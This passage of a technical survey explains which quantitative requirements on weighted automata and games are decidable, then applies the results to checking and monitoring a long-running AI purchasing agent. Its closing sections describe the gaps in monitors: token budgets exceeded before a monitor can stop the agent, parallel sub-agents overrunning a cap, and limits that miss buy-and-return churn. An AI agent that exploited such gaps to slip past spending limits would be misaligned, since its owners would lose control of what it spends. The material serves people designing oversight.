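Velner points out that the undecidability result also applies to games with the temporal logics of Boker and colleagues and of Tomita and colleagues, since both allow arbitrary combinations of long-run averages. Model checking for Boker and colleagues' logic is only PSPACE-complete, so adding an opponent makes the problem undecidable.

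Computing the best value the agent can guarantee is also impossible. When the machine halts, the environment can make the agent miss its thresholds by at least a fixed margin, so one could tell from the best value whether the machine halts. The margin depends on how many steps the machine takes, so the proof does not rule out an algorithm that approximates the best value to within a given error.

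### Finite memory and polynomial equations

Restricting the agent to strategies with finite memory, as real controllers require, does not make the problem easier. Velner (2012), in *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives*, proved that the restricted problem is equivalent to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, meaning that an algorithm for either would give one for the other. The equivalence holds even for requirements that use only "and", "or" and a single kind of limit, even though these are decidable when memory is unlimited.

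Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution. For example, over the rationals, x² + y² = 1 has the solution x = 3/5, y = 4/5, while x² + y² = 3 has none.

The link between games and equations is that a game can force the agent to satisfy a product. Let the environment choose again and again between two sides of a game with two weights, u and v. On each side the agent repeats two loops in proportions of its choice:

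- On the first side, the averages of u and v are q₁ and −q₂.
- On the second side, they are −p₁ and p₂.

All four numbers are positive. By mixing the two sides, the environment can bring the pair of averages to any rational point on the line segment between (q₁, −q₂) and (−p₁, p₂). The requirement is that the two averages are never both positive and never both negative:

(u ≤ 0 or v ≤ 0) and (u ≥ 0 or v ≥ 0).

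The segment runs from the lower right of the plane to the upper left. It avoids the upper right and the lower left only if it passes through (0, 0), which means that p₁·q₂ = p₂·q₁. For example, the segment between (2, −1) and (−4, 2) passes through (0, 0). But if the points are (2, −1) and (−3, 2), the environment can reach (1/8, 1/8), in the upper right, by choosing the first side 5/8 of the time.

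Together with linear conditions on the proportions, such products can express any polynomial equation. An agent with finite memory repeats each loop a whole number of times per cycle, so its proportions are rational. If an equation has only irrational solutions, the agent can come arbitrarily close to meeting the requirement but can never meet it exactly.

For this reason, the best value that finite-memory strategies can approach is computable. Allowing the proportions to be real numbers does not change this value, and Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers can then find it. An algorithm can also try finite-memory strategies one by one until it finds one within any given margin of the value. Velner notes that deciding whether a threshold can be met is usually no harder than computing the best value, but here it is harder because there may be no best strategy.

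### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (February 2026) describes the same problem for rational solutions as still wide open.

OpenAI settled the rational case in October 2026 by proving that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a rational solution. *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) showed that this is already true for equations with 48 unknowns.

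One way to prove such a result is to find a polynomial equation that picks out the integers among the rationals. Adding this equation for each unknown would then turn any question about integer solutions into one about rational solutions. OpenAI's proof did not provide a single equation of this kind, but Conant and colleagues soon found one with 221 additional unknowns. Sun reduced the number to 26 in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026).

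OpenAI's result and Velner's reduction together imply that the games with finite memory are undecidable as well. A search can still confirm that a winning strategy exists. It tries every finite-memory strategy in turn and checks whether the environment can defeat it, which is decidable because only the environment still has choices. If there is no winning strategy, the search may never end.

### Hidden information, recursion and total payoff

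Some games are undecidable even with a single average. According to Bruyère and colleagues, this is true of both mean-payoff games and energy games with imperfect information, where a player sees only part of the current state. Velner describes the usual way to prove such results. One side writes out a run of a counter machine, and the other guesses which counter to check and which kind of false zero test to look for. Because the first side cannot see this guess, it has to avoid every possible error. In Velner's own game both players see everything, so the proof uses resets instead of a hidden guess.

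Recursion also leads to undecidability. Suppose an agent's purchasing routine can call an approval routine, which can in turn call the purchasing routine. The unfinished calls form a stack that can grow without limit. Chatterjee and Velner distinguish between global strategies, which can use the whole history, and modular strategies, in which each routine remembers only what has happened since its current call began:

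| Recursive system | One average | Several averages |
|---|---|---|
| no opponent, global strategies | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| game, global strategies | undecidable | undecidable |
| game, modular strategies | NP-complete | undecidable |

With one average and modular strategies, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of routines, the number of their exits and the size of the weights are fixed.

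The last case concerns totals in finite games without hidden information. A total-payoff condition requires the lim inf or the lim sup of a running total to reach a threshold. With whole-number weights and a threshold of 0, the lim inf version means that the total is never negative from some point on. An energy game is similar, but its total may never be negative at all. Energy games are decidable with any number of weights, while total-payoff games with five weights, as noted earlier, are undecidable. Le Roux and colleagues add that games with several average-energy conditions, which concern the long-run average of the running total itself, are also undecidable.

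## Comparing two weighted automata

Most limits so far were fixed numbers, but a contract can also set a different limit for each sequence of events, for example 5 units for every standard order and 9 for every express one. Checking such a contract is an inclusion problem, which means deciding whether the automaton for the system's total ever returns more than the automaton for the limit. In 1994, Daniel Krob proved that no algorithm can decide this for all automata that return the lowest total among several runs.

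In a weighted automaton, each move reads one letter and has a weight, and the cost of a run is the sum of its weights. A deterministic automaton has only one run on each sequence. A nondeterministic one can have several, and a min-plus automaton returns the cost of the cheapest. (To keep things simple, assume that every sequence has at least one run.)

### Two delivery plans

Suppose each order goes to warehouse a or warehouse b, and the agent uses one of two delivery plans for the whole month. Plan A charges 2 for each order from a and nothing for orders from b. Plan B does the opposite. The contract allows 1 per order. The system automaton has two states, one for each plan, and chooses between them at the start:

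| Orders | Plan A | Plan B | System | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a a b | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| a b b b | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Inclusion holds here. With m orders from a and n from b, the two plans cost 2m and 2n. The cheaper plan costs at most their average, m + n, which is the allowance.

Plan A exceeds the allowance on the sequence a, and plan B exceeds it on the sequence b. A program that checks one run at a time therefore finds runs that exceed the allowance, but these don't show that inclusion fails, because it fails only if there is a sequence on which every run exceeds the allowance.

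Taking the minimum also assumes that the agent picks the right plan for orders it hasn't seen yet. *Unambiguous separators for tropical tree automata* (2019) lists optimisation as a use of min-plus automata and worst-case behaviour as a use of max-plus automata, which return the highest value of any run. With the maximum, the system has value 2 on the sequence a, and inclusion fails.

### Which automaton must be deterministic

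For min-plus automata, the system automaton must be deterministic because its value should be the smaller one, but the allowance automaton may be nondeterministic. A violation is then a sequence on which some run of the allowance automaton has a lower value than the system automaton's only run. To find one, Almagor and colleagues run the two automata side by side, subtract one weight from the other at each step, and use a shortest-path algorithm.

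If the system automaton is nondeterministic, a violation involves all its runs at once, and inclusion becomes undecidable:

| System | Allowance | Is the system's cost at most the allowance? | Are the two always equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | deterministic | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| deterministic | nondeterministic | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| nondeterministic | deterministic | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |
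| nondeterministic | nondeterministic | undecidable | undecidable |

For max-plus automata, the roles are reversed. The system's highest-weight run must stay within the allowance, so any run that exceeds it is a violation. The system may therefore be nondeterministic, but the allowance automaton must be deterministic.

Both automata may be nondeterministic if the system takes the maximum over its runs and the allowance takes the minimum. Inclusion then means that no run of the system has a higher value than any run of the allowance automaton on the same sequence. The shortest-path method can refute this by finding one pair of runs that violates it. This combination suits a cautious check, which assumes the worst outcome of the system's choices and the strictest reading of the contract.

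### Guessing where a log is wrong

Krob's proof is algebraic and starts from Hilbert's tenth problem for integers. Almagor and colleagues gave a more direct proof with two-counter machines. Their automaton reads a log of the commands that a machine has supposedly carried out. It returns 1 if the log is correct and ends with the machine halting with both counters at 0, and at most 0 for any other log. Here is a small machine:

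1. add 1 to x
2. if x = 0, go to line 5; otherwise go to line 3
3. subtract 1 from x
4. go to line 2
5. halt

For a zero test, the log records only the line the machine goes to next. The correct log is "add x, go to 3, subtract x, go to 2, go to 5, halt".

At the start, each run of the automaton chooses one of five parts:

- The command checker follows the program. Its total stays at 0 until the log reaches "halt", which adds 1. If a command is out of place, the run stops changing its total and ends with 0.
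- The positive checker for x starts at 1 and follows the counter, so its total is x + 1. When the log claims that x is positive, the run can subtract 1 and freeze its total, which is then x.
- The zero checker for x also starts at 1 but moves in the opposite direction, so its total is 1 − x. When the log claims that x is zero, the run can freeze this total.
- The last two parts do the same for y.

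If the log wrongly claims that x is positive, a run of the positive checker can freeze at 0. If it wrongly claims that x is zero, a run of the zero checker can freeze at 0 or less. The next table compares the correct log with two false ones. In the first false log, the machine leaves the loop too early, and in the second it goes round once too often:

| Log | Command checker | Cheapest run of the positive checker | Cheapest run of the zero checker | Value |
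|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| add x, go to 5, halt | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| add x, go to 3, subtract x, go to 2, go to 3, subtract x, go to 2, go to 5, halt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A single run cannot check every test in the log, because it has to freeze its total to record an error. A nondeterministic automaton can use a separate run for each test. If a test fails, the run that checks it records the error, and the minimum over all runs is that run's value. The value is 1 only if no run finds an error, so the minimum requires every test to pass, as "always" does in the reduction for LTL.

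The zero checkers also detect a machine that halts with a nonzero counter. Requiring the counters to be zero at the end loses no generality, since a program can empty its counters before it halts.

The automaton's value is therefore at most 0 on every sequence exactly when the machine never halts in this way. No algorithm can decide whether this holds, even with only the weights −1, 0 and 1. A deterministic automaton can assign 0 to every sequence, so inclusion is undecidable for a nondeterministic system with a deterministic allowance.

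Even without negative weights, no algorithm can settle all cases. Adding 1 to every weight in both automata raises both values by the length of the sequence, so the result of the comparison stays the same. The system then has weights 0, 1 and 2, and the allowance is 1 per event. The example with two delivery plans has this form, though a short argument was enough to settle it.

*Comparison of max-plus automata and joint spectral radius of tropical matrices* (2016) proves that comparison is undecidable even for automata with fewer than 600 states and six letters. The proof uses a universal two-counter machine, which can simulate any other, and the starting value of the first counter appears only in the weights.

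In the proof by Almagor and colleagues, the number of runs grows only linearly with the length of the log. They note that equality is decidable if the number of runs for each sequence has a fixed limit.

### Natural numbers and integers

Comparing an automaton with a constant is sometimes easier than comparing it with another automaton. Almagor and colleagues worked out the complexity for several such questions:

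| Question | Deterministic | Nondeterministic, natural-number weights | Nondeterministic, integer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some sequence cost less than c? | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Does every sequence cost less than c? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Does some sequence cost exactly c? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Does every sequence cost exactly c? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
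| Is there any upper limit on the cost? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The second row is the budget question. For natural-number weights, the checker records the smallest total weight of any run to each state and stops counting at c, like the counters with a maximum value in the section on windows. With c = 10, each state has 12 possible entries: 0 to 9, "10 or more" and "not reachable". An automaton with five states therefore has at most 12^5 = 248,832 combinations.

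*Up-To Techniques for Weighted Systems* (Bonchi, König and Küpper, 2017) gives an algorithm that generates such combinations one at a time and skips those whose result follows from earlier ones.

As before, counters with a maximum value do not work if weights can be negative or if the problem requires comparing two growing totals, as the allowance problem does.

The problem in the fourth row of the table is decidable even for integers. Each repetition of a loop with negative total weight would lower a run's total, so the total could not be the same for every sequence. If there is no such loop, Johnson's algorithm, a standard graph method, can remove the negative weights. For example, if the move from p to q has weight −3 and the move back has weight 5, the weights can be changed to 0 and 2. The loop's total is still 2, and an adjustment at the start or end of a run corrects any other change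 in its total.

This also explains why equality with a deterministic automaton is decidable while inclusion may not be. Two automata are equal if their difference is exactly 0 on every sequence, and checking this is a question of the fourth kind. Finding a negative loop doesn't determine whether inclusion holds, because the loop gives some sequences very low values but another sequence may still exceed the allowance.

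### Removing the nondeterminism

If a nondeterministic system automaton has a deterministic equivalent, one can use that for the comparison. An equivalent always exists for automata without weights, but may not exist for min-plus automata, as in the example of the two delivery plans.

After the orders a, a, b, plan A costs 4 and the other plan costs 2. A deterministic automaton could charge the lower cost, 2, and store the difference, 2. But after n orders from a, plan A is 2n units more expensive, and n + 1 orders from b would then make it the cheaper plan. The automaton would therefore need to store n however large it is, which is impossible with finitely many states.

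A min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is some bound B such that a run whose weight is more than B above the lowest can never later become the run with the lowest weight. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025) proved in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* that an algorithm can test this, which had been an open question since the 1990s.

The procedure runs two searches in parallel. The first goes through all deterministic automata and compares each with the original. The second looks for a finite description of sequences whose gaps grow without limit. One of the two must succeed, but the proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

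A follow-up paper, *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026), shows how to compute a number from the automaton such that any larger gap proves that no bound B exists, so it is enough to look for one gap above this number. The running time is primitive recursive, which still allows an enormous number of steps.

These results give a complete procedure for inclusion whenever the system automaton has a deterministic equivalent. The first search finds the equivalent, and the shortest-path method then compares it with the allowance. If the system automaton has no deterministic equivalent, inclusion may hold or fail. For the two delivery plans, it holds with an allowance of 1 per order and would fail on the sequence a b with any smaller allowance. Krob's theorem still applies to automata without a deterministic equivalent.

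### Sequences with only one letter

If the alphabet has only one letter, a sequence is determined by its length. In this case, deciding whether a min-plus automaton has a deterministic equivalent is coNP-complete, as Almagor, Jecker and colleagues (2026) proved in *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring*.

To keep its average weight low, a long run should spend most of its time in a loop with a low average weight. For an automaton with |Q| states, there is a run of minimum average weight that repeats a single loop and has fewer than 2|Q|² other steps. The automaton is therefore equivalent to the minimum of at most |Q| deterministic automata, each with at most 2|Q|² + |Q| states. An algorithm can compute these deterministic automata in polynomial time.

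Deciding whether the costs have an upper limit is also coNP-complete, and so is deciding whether a deterministic machine could use fewer registers. Such a machine stores numbers in its registers and updates them by adding constants and taking minimums. The two delivery plans need two registers, one for each. If the alphabet has more than one letter, it is undecidable whether fewer registers are enough.

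The decomposition also makes inclusion decidable for one letter. Suppose the agent can pay 5 at the start and 1 per step, or nothing at the start and 3 per step. After n steps it has spent the smaller of 5 + n and 3n. Compare this with an allowance of 2n + 2:

| Steps | First option | Second option | System | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
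| 4 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 10 |

From step 3 on, the system's total rises by 1 per step while the allowance rises by 2, so the total cannot exceed the allowance later. In general, the checker can divide the lengths into finitely many classes by their remainder modulo a common period of the loops. Within each class, both totals eventually grow at a constant rate, so the checker compares the rates and finitely many early values.

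This doesn't help with two or more letters, because their order can encode a log, which makes the problem undecidable again. Two letters are enough, since each command in the log can be written as a different number of a's followed by a b.

### Long-run averages

A limit-average automaton reads an infinite sequence and returns the long-run average of the weights instead of their sum. If it is nondeterministic, it again returns the lowest value over its runs.

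If the system automaton is deterministic, inclusion can still be decided in polynomial time. A violation exists exactly when the two automata, running side by side, can repeat a loop on which the system has the higher average.

If it is nondeterministic, inclusion is undecidable again. The log automaton needs one more letter, "reset", which Almagor and colleagues originally added to prove that no algorithm can tell whether costs have an upper limit. After a reset, runs that have halted or frozen restart but keep their totals. Any other run loses 1 at every later step.

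If the simulated machine halts with empty counters, repeating its correct log with a reset after each copy raises the total of every run by at least 1 per round. For the six-command log above, the average is therefore at least 1/7. If the machine does not halt this way, every log has a run that ends with 0 or less. Joining such runs keeps the total at or below 0 at each reset, so the lim inf of the average is at most 0. If there are only finitely many resets, the command checker has a run whose average is at most 0.

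Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 with mean-payoff expressions. These combine the values of deterministic limit-average automata using minimum, maximum, addition and multiplication by −1. The costs of the two delivery plans become

min(LimInfAvg(plan A), LimInfAvg(plan B)).

To check that one expression E is always at most another expression F, one can check that E − F is never positive. Since E − F is itself a mean-payoff expression, inclusion becomes a comparison with a constant. The deterministic automata run side by side on the same sequence, and the possible values depend on their accumulation points, as in the section on long-run averages in LTL. Velner proved in 2012 that this and the other usual questions about the expressions are PSPACE-complete. (Games over the same expressions are undecidable, by his later result on games with several averages.)

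In the example, the shares of a and b add up to 1 at every step, so their lim infs add up to at most 1. The lower of the two is therefore at most 1/2 and the expression is at most 1, which keeps the system within its allowance. With lim sup instead, the system can exceed it. If the orders alternate between longer and longer phases of a's and b's, each plan's average repeatedly comes close to 2, and the expression has the value 2.

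An expression has a fixed number of deterministic parts, however long the sequence is, so it cannot start a new run to check each test in a log, as the undecidability proof requires. This limits what expressions can describe, and some nondeterministic limit-average automata have no equivalent expression.

### Automata that call other automata

Some contracts limit the average cost of handling an order, from when the agent places it until it is delivered. A nested weighted automaton can compute this average. At each order, its main automaton starts a subordinate automaton that adds up the costs until delivery and returns the total. The main automaton then combines the returned values, for example into a long-run average.

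For nested automata, even deterministic ones, it can be undecidable whether some sequence has a value of at most a given constant. *Nested Weighted Automata* (2015) proves this for the case where each subordinate automaton returns a sum and the main automaton returns the least upper bound of those sums.

The proof again simulates a two-counter machine. Between two zero tests of the same counter, one subordinate computes increases minus decreases, and another computes decreases minus increases. The least upper bound is at most 0 only if neither result is ever positive. Since the two results are negatives of each other, both must then be 0, so the counter is back at 0 at every zero test. This requires no nondeterministic guessing, because the automaton can start a new pair of subordinates for every test.

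Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop showed in 2016 that a limit on the number of subordinates active at once, called the automaton's width, helps when the main automaton computes a long-run average. If the agent always waits for one order to arrive before placing the next, width 1 is enough to compute the average cost per order. An ordinary limit-average automaton still cannot compute this average, because it divides by the number of steps rather than the number of orders.

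If the width is k, a larger automaton can record the states of all active subordinates and add their current weights immediately. Roughly, it then needs to compare only one total with the number of orders. For a fixed k, deciding whether some sequence has an average below a constant takes polynomial time, as it does for ordinary limit-average automata. If k is part of the input and written in unary, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

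### Discounted sums

A discounted-sum automaton counts later weights less. It multiplies the weight at step i by λ^i, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. With λ = 1/2, a weight of 4 at every step gives a total of 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8.

*Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018) proved that inclusion is PSPACE-complete when 1/λ is a whole number, even if both automata are nondeterministic. The algorithm uses a finite automaton that reads two sequences of weights and determines which has the larger discounted sum. Ordinary methods for automata without weights can then check whether, as inclusion requires, every run of the allowance automaton has a run of the system whose discounted sum is no larger.

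Suppose the two sequences differ by −1, 0 or 1 at each step, and λ = 1/2. The automaton records the difference so far, measured in units of the current step:

new gap = 2 · old gap + new difference.

All later steps together can change the gap by at most 1, so the comparison is settled once the gap reaches 2 or −2. Until then, the automaton only has to store a gap of −1, 0 or 1.

With λ = 2/3, the old gap is multiplied by 3/2 instead, and later steps can change it by up to 2. If the differences are 1, −1, −1, 1 and −1, the gaps are

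1, 1/2, −1/4, 5/8, −1/16.

The denominator doubles at each step, and the comparison may never be settled. A finite automaton cannot store all these fractions. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) notes that finite automata can compare discounted sums with every rational threshold only if 1/λ is a whole number. For other values of λ, it is still unknown which thresholds finite automata can handle.

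Inclusion could still be decidable without the finite automaton, which is only one way to solve the problem. *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) lists inclusion with a non-integer 1/λ as open. It gives algorithms for any rational λ when the automaton with the smaller value is deterministic, the same condition as for min-plus automata.

A question that mentions no automata helps to explain why the general case is so hard. The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of given weights has a discounted sum of exactly t. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, showed that an algorithm for strict inclusion on infinite sequences would solve it:

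1. Shift the weights so that the target becomes 0.
2. Build an automaton with two runs on each sequence. One adds up the discounted weights and the other adds up their negatives.
3. The lower of the two values is less than 0, unless both are exactly 0.

The automaton's value is therefore below 0 on every sequence exactly when no sequence reaches the target. As with the delivery plans, two runs are enough to cause this difficulty.

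With two weights, the target problem is decidable if λ is at least 1/2 or if 1/λ is a whole number. Factors such as 2/5 fit neither case. The factor 2/5 arises from a variant of the Cantor set, formed by removing the middle fifth of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle fifth of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Each new piece is 2/5 as long as the one it came from. Deciding whether a given fraction belongs to this set is a special case of the target problem, and no general method for it is known.

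*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) described the target problem as still open in September 2026. An algorithm for strict inclusion with every rational discount factor would have solved it, so no such algorithm was known then.

Deciding whether an automaton's value is always below t is hard only when some sequence of the available weights adds up to exactly t. Otherwise, the method of Boker, Henzinger and Otop can decide it, because there is a fixed number of steps after which every sequence is clearly too high or too low.

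They also solved the strict problem for finite sequences when all accepting runs on the same sequence have the same value. The check uses only polynomial space, even if 1/λ is not a whole number.

Discount factors can also differ between automata or within one automaton. If each automaton has its own factor λ and 1/λ is a whole number for both, inclusion is decidable. If each move can have a different factor, inclusion is undecidable, even if 1/λ is always a whole number. Boker and Hefetz (2023), in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, found that it is decidable again when a fixed rule sets the factors, whichever run the automaton follows. For example, every purchase could have the factor 1/2 and every refund 1/3.

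For 1/λ strictly between 1 and 2, *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) presents an algorithm that may return an approximate answer when it cannot find an exact one.

If chance determines the system's moves and the budget is a fixed number t, exact ties are no longer an obstacle. Bertrand and colleagues showed how to compute the probability that a finite Markov chain has a discounted sum of exactly t. For each sequence, they look at the discounted sum of the part that remains at each step. The sequences that sum to t and have infinitely many different remaining sums have a total probability of 0. A finite automaton can recognise the other sequences that sum to t.

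The same method approximates the probability that discounted spending exceeds a budget, to any desired precision. For some runs, the first n steps don't determine whether spending will exceed the budget. As n grows, the probability of these undecided runs tends to the probability of spending exactly the budget, which the algorithm can compute and subtract.

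## Checkable requirements for a long-running AI agent

A complete procedure exists for checking five common kinds of limit on the purchasing agent. The agent may buy whenever it is idle, and any purchase may lead to a refund, so it violates all five limits in this table. The last column gives the strictest limit that holds on every run.

| Requirement | Formula | Method | Strictest limit that holds |
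|---|---|---|---|
| Net spending never exceeds 10 | AG(Sum(spend) ≤ 10) | shortest path | none |
| At every step, at most 1/4 of the steps so far were errors | AG(Avg(error) ≤ 1/4) | shortest path, after subtracting 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Any ten consecutive steps cost at most 12 | G(spend ≤ 12 over the last ten steps) | totals of unfinished stretches | 15 |
| In the long run, at most 1/10 of the steps are errors | LimSupAvg(error) ≤ 1/10 | averages of cycles | 1/3 |
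| Completed orders stayed open for at most 3/2 steps on average | AG(completed → cAvg ≤ 3/2) | shortest path, on one new running total | 2 |

In the last row, an order is open from the purchase until the agent returns to idle. This takes one step without a refund and two steps with a refund, so an average of at most 3/2 means that refunded purchases never outnumber the others.

### Harm that these limits miss

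A cap on net spending applies to the agent's entire run. With a cap of 10, the agent can make at most eight purchases, even if the merchant partly refunds every one, and then must stop permanently. A long-running agent more likely needs a monthly budget, which limits net spending from the start of each month to any point in that month. A shortest-path search can check this too. Net spending also doesn't show how much the agent buys and returns. If refunds were full, the agent could buy and return goods forever at a net cost of 0.

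The error rate has a different loophole. As in the first section, idle steps allow more errors later, although idling doesn't make the agent better at buying. Counting errors per purchase, with controlled accumulation, stops idle steps from having this effect, but a long series of good purchases still allows some extra errors. The limit is harsh at the start of a run, because a refund at step 2 already brings the rate to 1/3. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) avoids this by applying a rate requirement only after a burn-in period. In the formula, a label that becomes true after, say, 100 steps has the same effect.

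The ten-step limit prevents bursts of spending but still permits a large total over time. An agent that spends 12 units in every ten steps has spent 1200 after 1000 steps. Any finite number of errors leaves the long-run error rate unchanged, so a requirement on that rate makes sense only alongside a limit that applies earlier. Cano and colleagues combine two such requirements. The running average must stay within one range, and its limiting value must lie in a narrower one. Both must hold on every run, so an owner can check them separately.

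An average waiting time can hide one very late order. If orders could stay open longer, then after 200 orders of one step each, the next could take 101 steps and the average would still be below the limit of 3/2. The limit doesn't apply to an order that never completes, because the formula tests the average only at completions. The owner should therefore also require G(buy → F idle), which is plain LTL.

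### Three requirements without a general procedure

The remaining requirements belong to classes that no algorithm covers completely.

**A spending promise with a condition.** The agent now deals with two merchants and claims refunds from both. Each merchant's balance is the total the agent has claimed minus the total it has received. The promise is that net spending never exceeds 10, provided that no merchant ever overpays and that a merchant's balance is 0 whenever the agent audits it:

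G(accounts in order) → G(Sum(spend) ≤ 10).

Two balances that must be 0 at certain points can encode a two-counter machine, so model checking is undecidable for requirements of this form.

**Freedom in return for a good record.** The company reviews the agent's record with each merchant separately. The agent may order from a merchant without approval exactly when at least half of the earlier steps count as good for that merchant. If every review has the right outcome, the agent must eventually finish its orders:

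G(reviews correct) → F(finished).

The reviews act like the zero tests of a counter machine. With one merchant, the majority condition amounts to a single running total and the problem is decidable, but with two merchants it is undecidable.

Before replacing an old agent with a new one, the owner wants to know that, on every list of orders, the new agent's worst case costs no more than the old agent's. Both agents can handle a list in several ways, so this is the inclusion problem for two nondeterministic max-plus automata, which is undecidable.

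Each of the three has replacements that a program can check:

| Requirement | Replacement | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending promise | the spending cap without the condition | agents that keep to the cap only because refunds arrive will fail |
| Spending promise | balances of at most 20 | the agent must sometimes wait for payment before claiming more |
| Spending promise | long-run rates of refunds and spending | there is no limit on any finite total |
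| Good record | a majority of the last ten steps | older errors no longer count |
| Good record | a score that stops at −20 and 20 | a good record beyond 20 earns nothing |
| Reference agent | a reference with one fixed way to handle each list | some acceptable agents will fail |
| All three | a check of the first 30 days | later behaviour remains unchecked |

With balances from 0 to 20, there are 21 · 21 = 441 combinations. Multiplying by the 12 cases for spending (0 to 10 and "over") gives 5292 for each state of the agent. If the owner cannot limit the balances, the checker can mark a balance above 20 as unknown and let all later audits of that merchant pass. It still finds every violation, but it may also report some that cannot happen.

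Long-run rates work even for the original three-state agent. The requirement

LimInfAvg(refund) ≥ 1/4 → LimSupAvg(spend) ≤ 5/8

holds, because 5/8 is the highest average spending in the triangle of possible averages once refunds fill at least a quarter of the steps. But a merchant whose debt grows more and more slowly can satisfy any condition on rates and still owe an unlimited amount.

The score may be a better rule than the majority it replaces. It rises by 1 for each good step and falls by 1 for each bad one, and the agent keeps its freedom while the score is at least 0. After 10,000 good steps, an agent under an exact majority rule would keep its freedom through 10,000 bad ones, but the score would drop below 0 at the 21st. The score also takes less computation to check, because two merchants with 41 possible scores each give 1,681 combinations, compared with over a million for ten-step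 records.

A fixed reference makes the comparison stricter, as long as it handles each list in a way the old agent could have chosen. The reference's cost is then at most the old agent's worst case, so a new agent that passes also meets the original requirement. The reference may even depend on later orders, provided it has only one accepting run for each list. According to *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring*, the usual problems are also decidable for such "unambiguous" automata.

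If the owner instead judges the new agent by the lowest-weight way it can handle a list, a deterministic reference is not enough, but a fixed limit still works if the weights are natural numbers. Bonchi and colleagues represent the limit by an extra state whose loops all have weight 0. The limit is the same however many orders a list contains, so it suits lists of limited length.

A proof over a finite horizon can sometimes cover the whole future. If the company clears all accounts and records at the end of each month and restarts the agent in the same state, a proof for one month applies to every month.

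### Checking the agent while it runs

Undecidability concerns all possible futures of an agent, but a monitor follows only the history that happens. It can compute that history's totals with a few additions per step, including those for the spending promise and the majority reviews. For a finished list of orders, it can also compute the reference agent's worst case by storing the highest total for each state.

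A monitor cannot warn of a breach that lies several steps ahead. For some requirements, it can never report a breach at all, because no finite history violates them. A limit on the long-run error rate is one example. Another is "every order is eventually confirmed", since the confirmation might still come.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) keep such requirements pending until the session ends. Their system, ContrAgent, checks the tool calls of agents built on language models. At the end of a session, it reminds the agent of anything still pending and counts whatever remains undone as a failure. An agent that runs for months has no session end, so its owner needs to set a deadline, such as confirmation within 50 steps.

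Conditional promises cause another difficulty, because a promise can appear broken before it is clear whether it applies. Suppose spending reaches 12 at step 7 while all accounts are in order, and an audit fails at step 9. At step 7 the agent appears to have broken the promise, but the failed audit means that the promise never applied. ContrAgent separates the condition, which it calls an assumption, from the agent's guarantee. It records a failure as soon as the guarantee can no longer be met, provided the assumption could still hold. After the session, it evaluates the complete history and removes the failure if the assumption turned out to be false.

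A monitor can prevent a breach if it knows how much a call will spend or use before the call runs. ContrAgent evaluates a proposed call together with its effect on the counters, and rejects the call before it runs if it would break a limit. This works for a payment of a known amount, but the number of tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) is known only after a call is complete. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports a case where an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it.

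The alternative is to reserve an estimated cost before each call and refuse the call if the reservation would exceed the agent's spending cap. Khan tested this approach and found that it kept agents within their caps, but the default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. The approach can't guarantee the cap for models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

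Sub-agents working in parallel can exceed a cap even when the estimate is correct. If 10 units remain, two sub-agents can both read that number and then each spend 8. In Khan's test of this kind of delegation, unprotected code exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a counter with a proper lock never did.

### Monitors for sums, averages and fairness

General-purpose monitors that handle sums and averages are older than today's AI agents. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extends a temporal logic with operators modelled on database queries and gives a monitoring algorithm for it. The tool MonPoly supports sums, averages, minimums and maximums. One requirement it can check, given in *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017), is that no user may have more than five withdrawal peaks in 31 days, where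 a peak is at least twice the average over the last 31 days.

Such formulas can keep a separate total for every user, whereas a weighted structure has a fixed number of variables. An owner can therefore monitor a limit on refunds per customer without knowing how many customers there will be.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator that counts the steps within an interval at which a condition is true and compares the count with a threshold. The paper uses it to monitor a small power grid and an artificial pancreas. For the purchasing agent, the operator could express a limit on the time spent over budget within any 24 hours. Because the window has a fixed length, the limit could also be checked in advance on a finite model.

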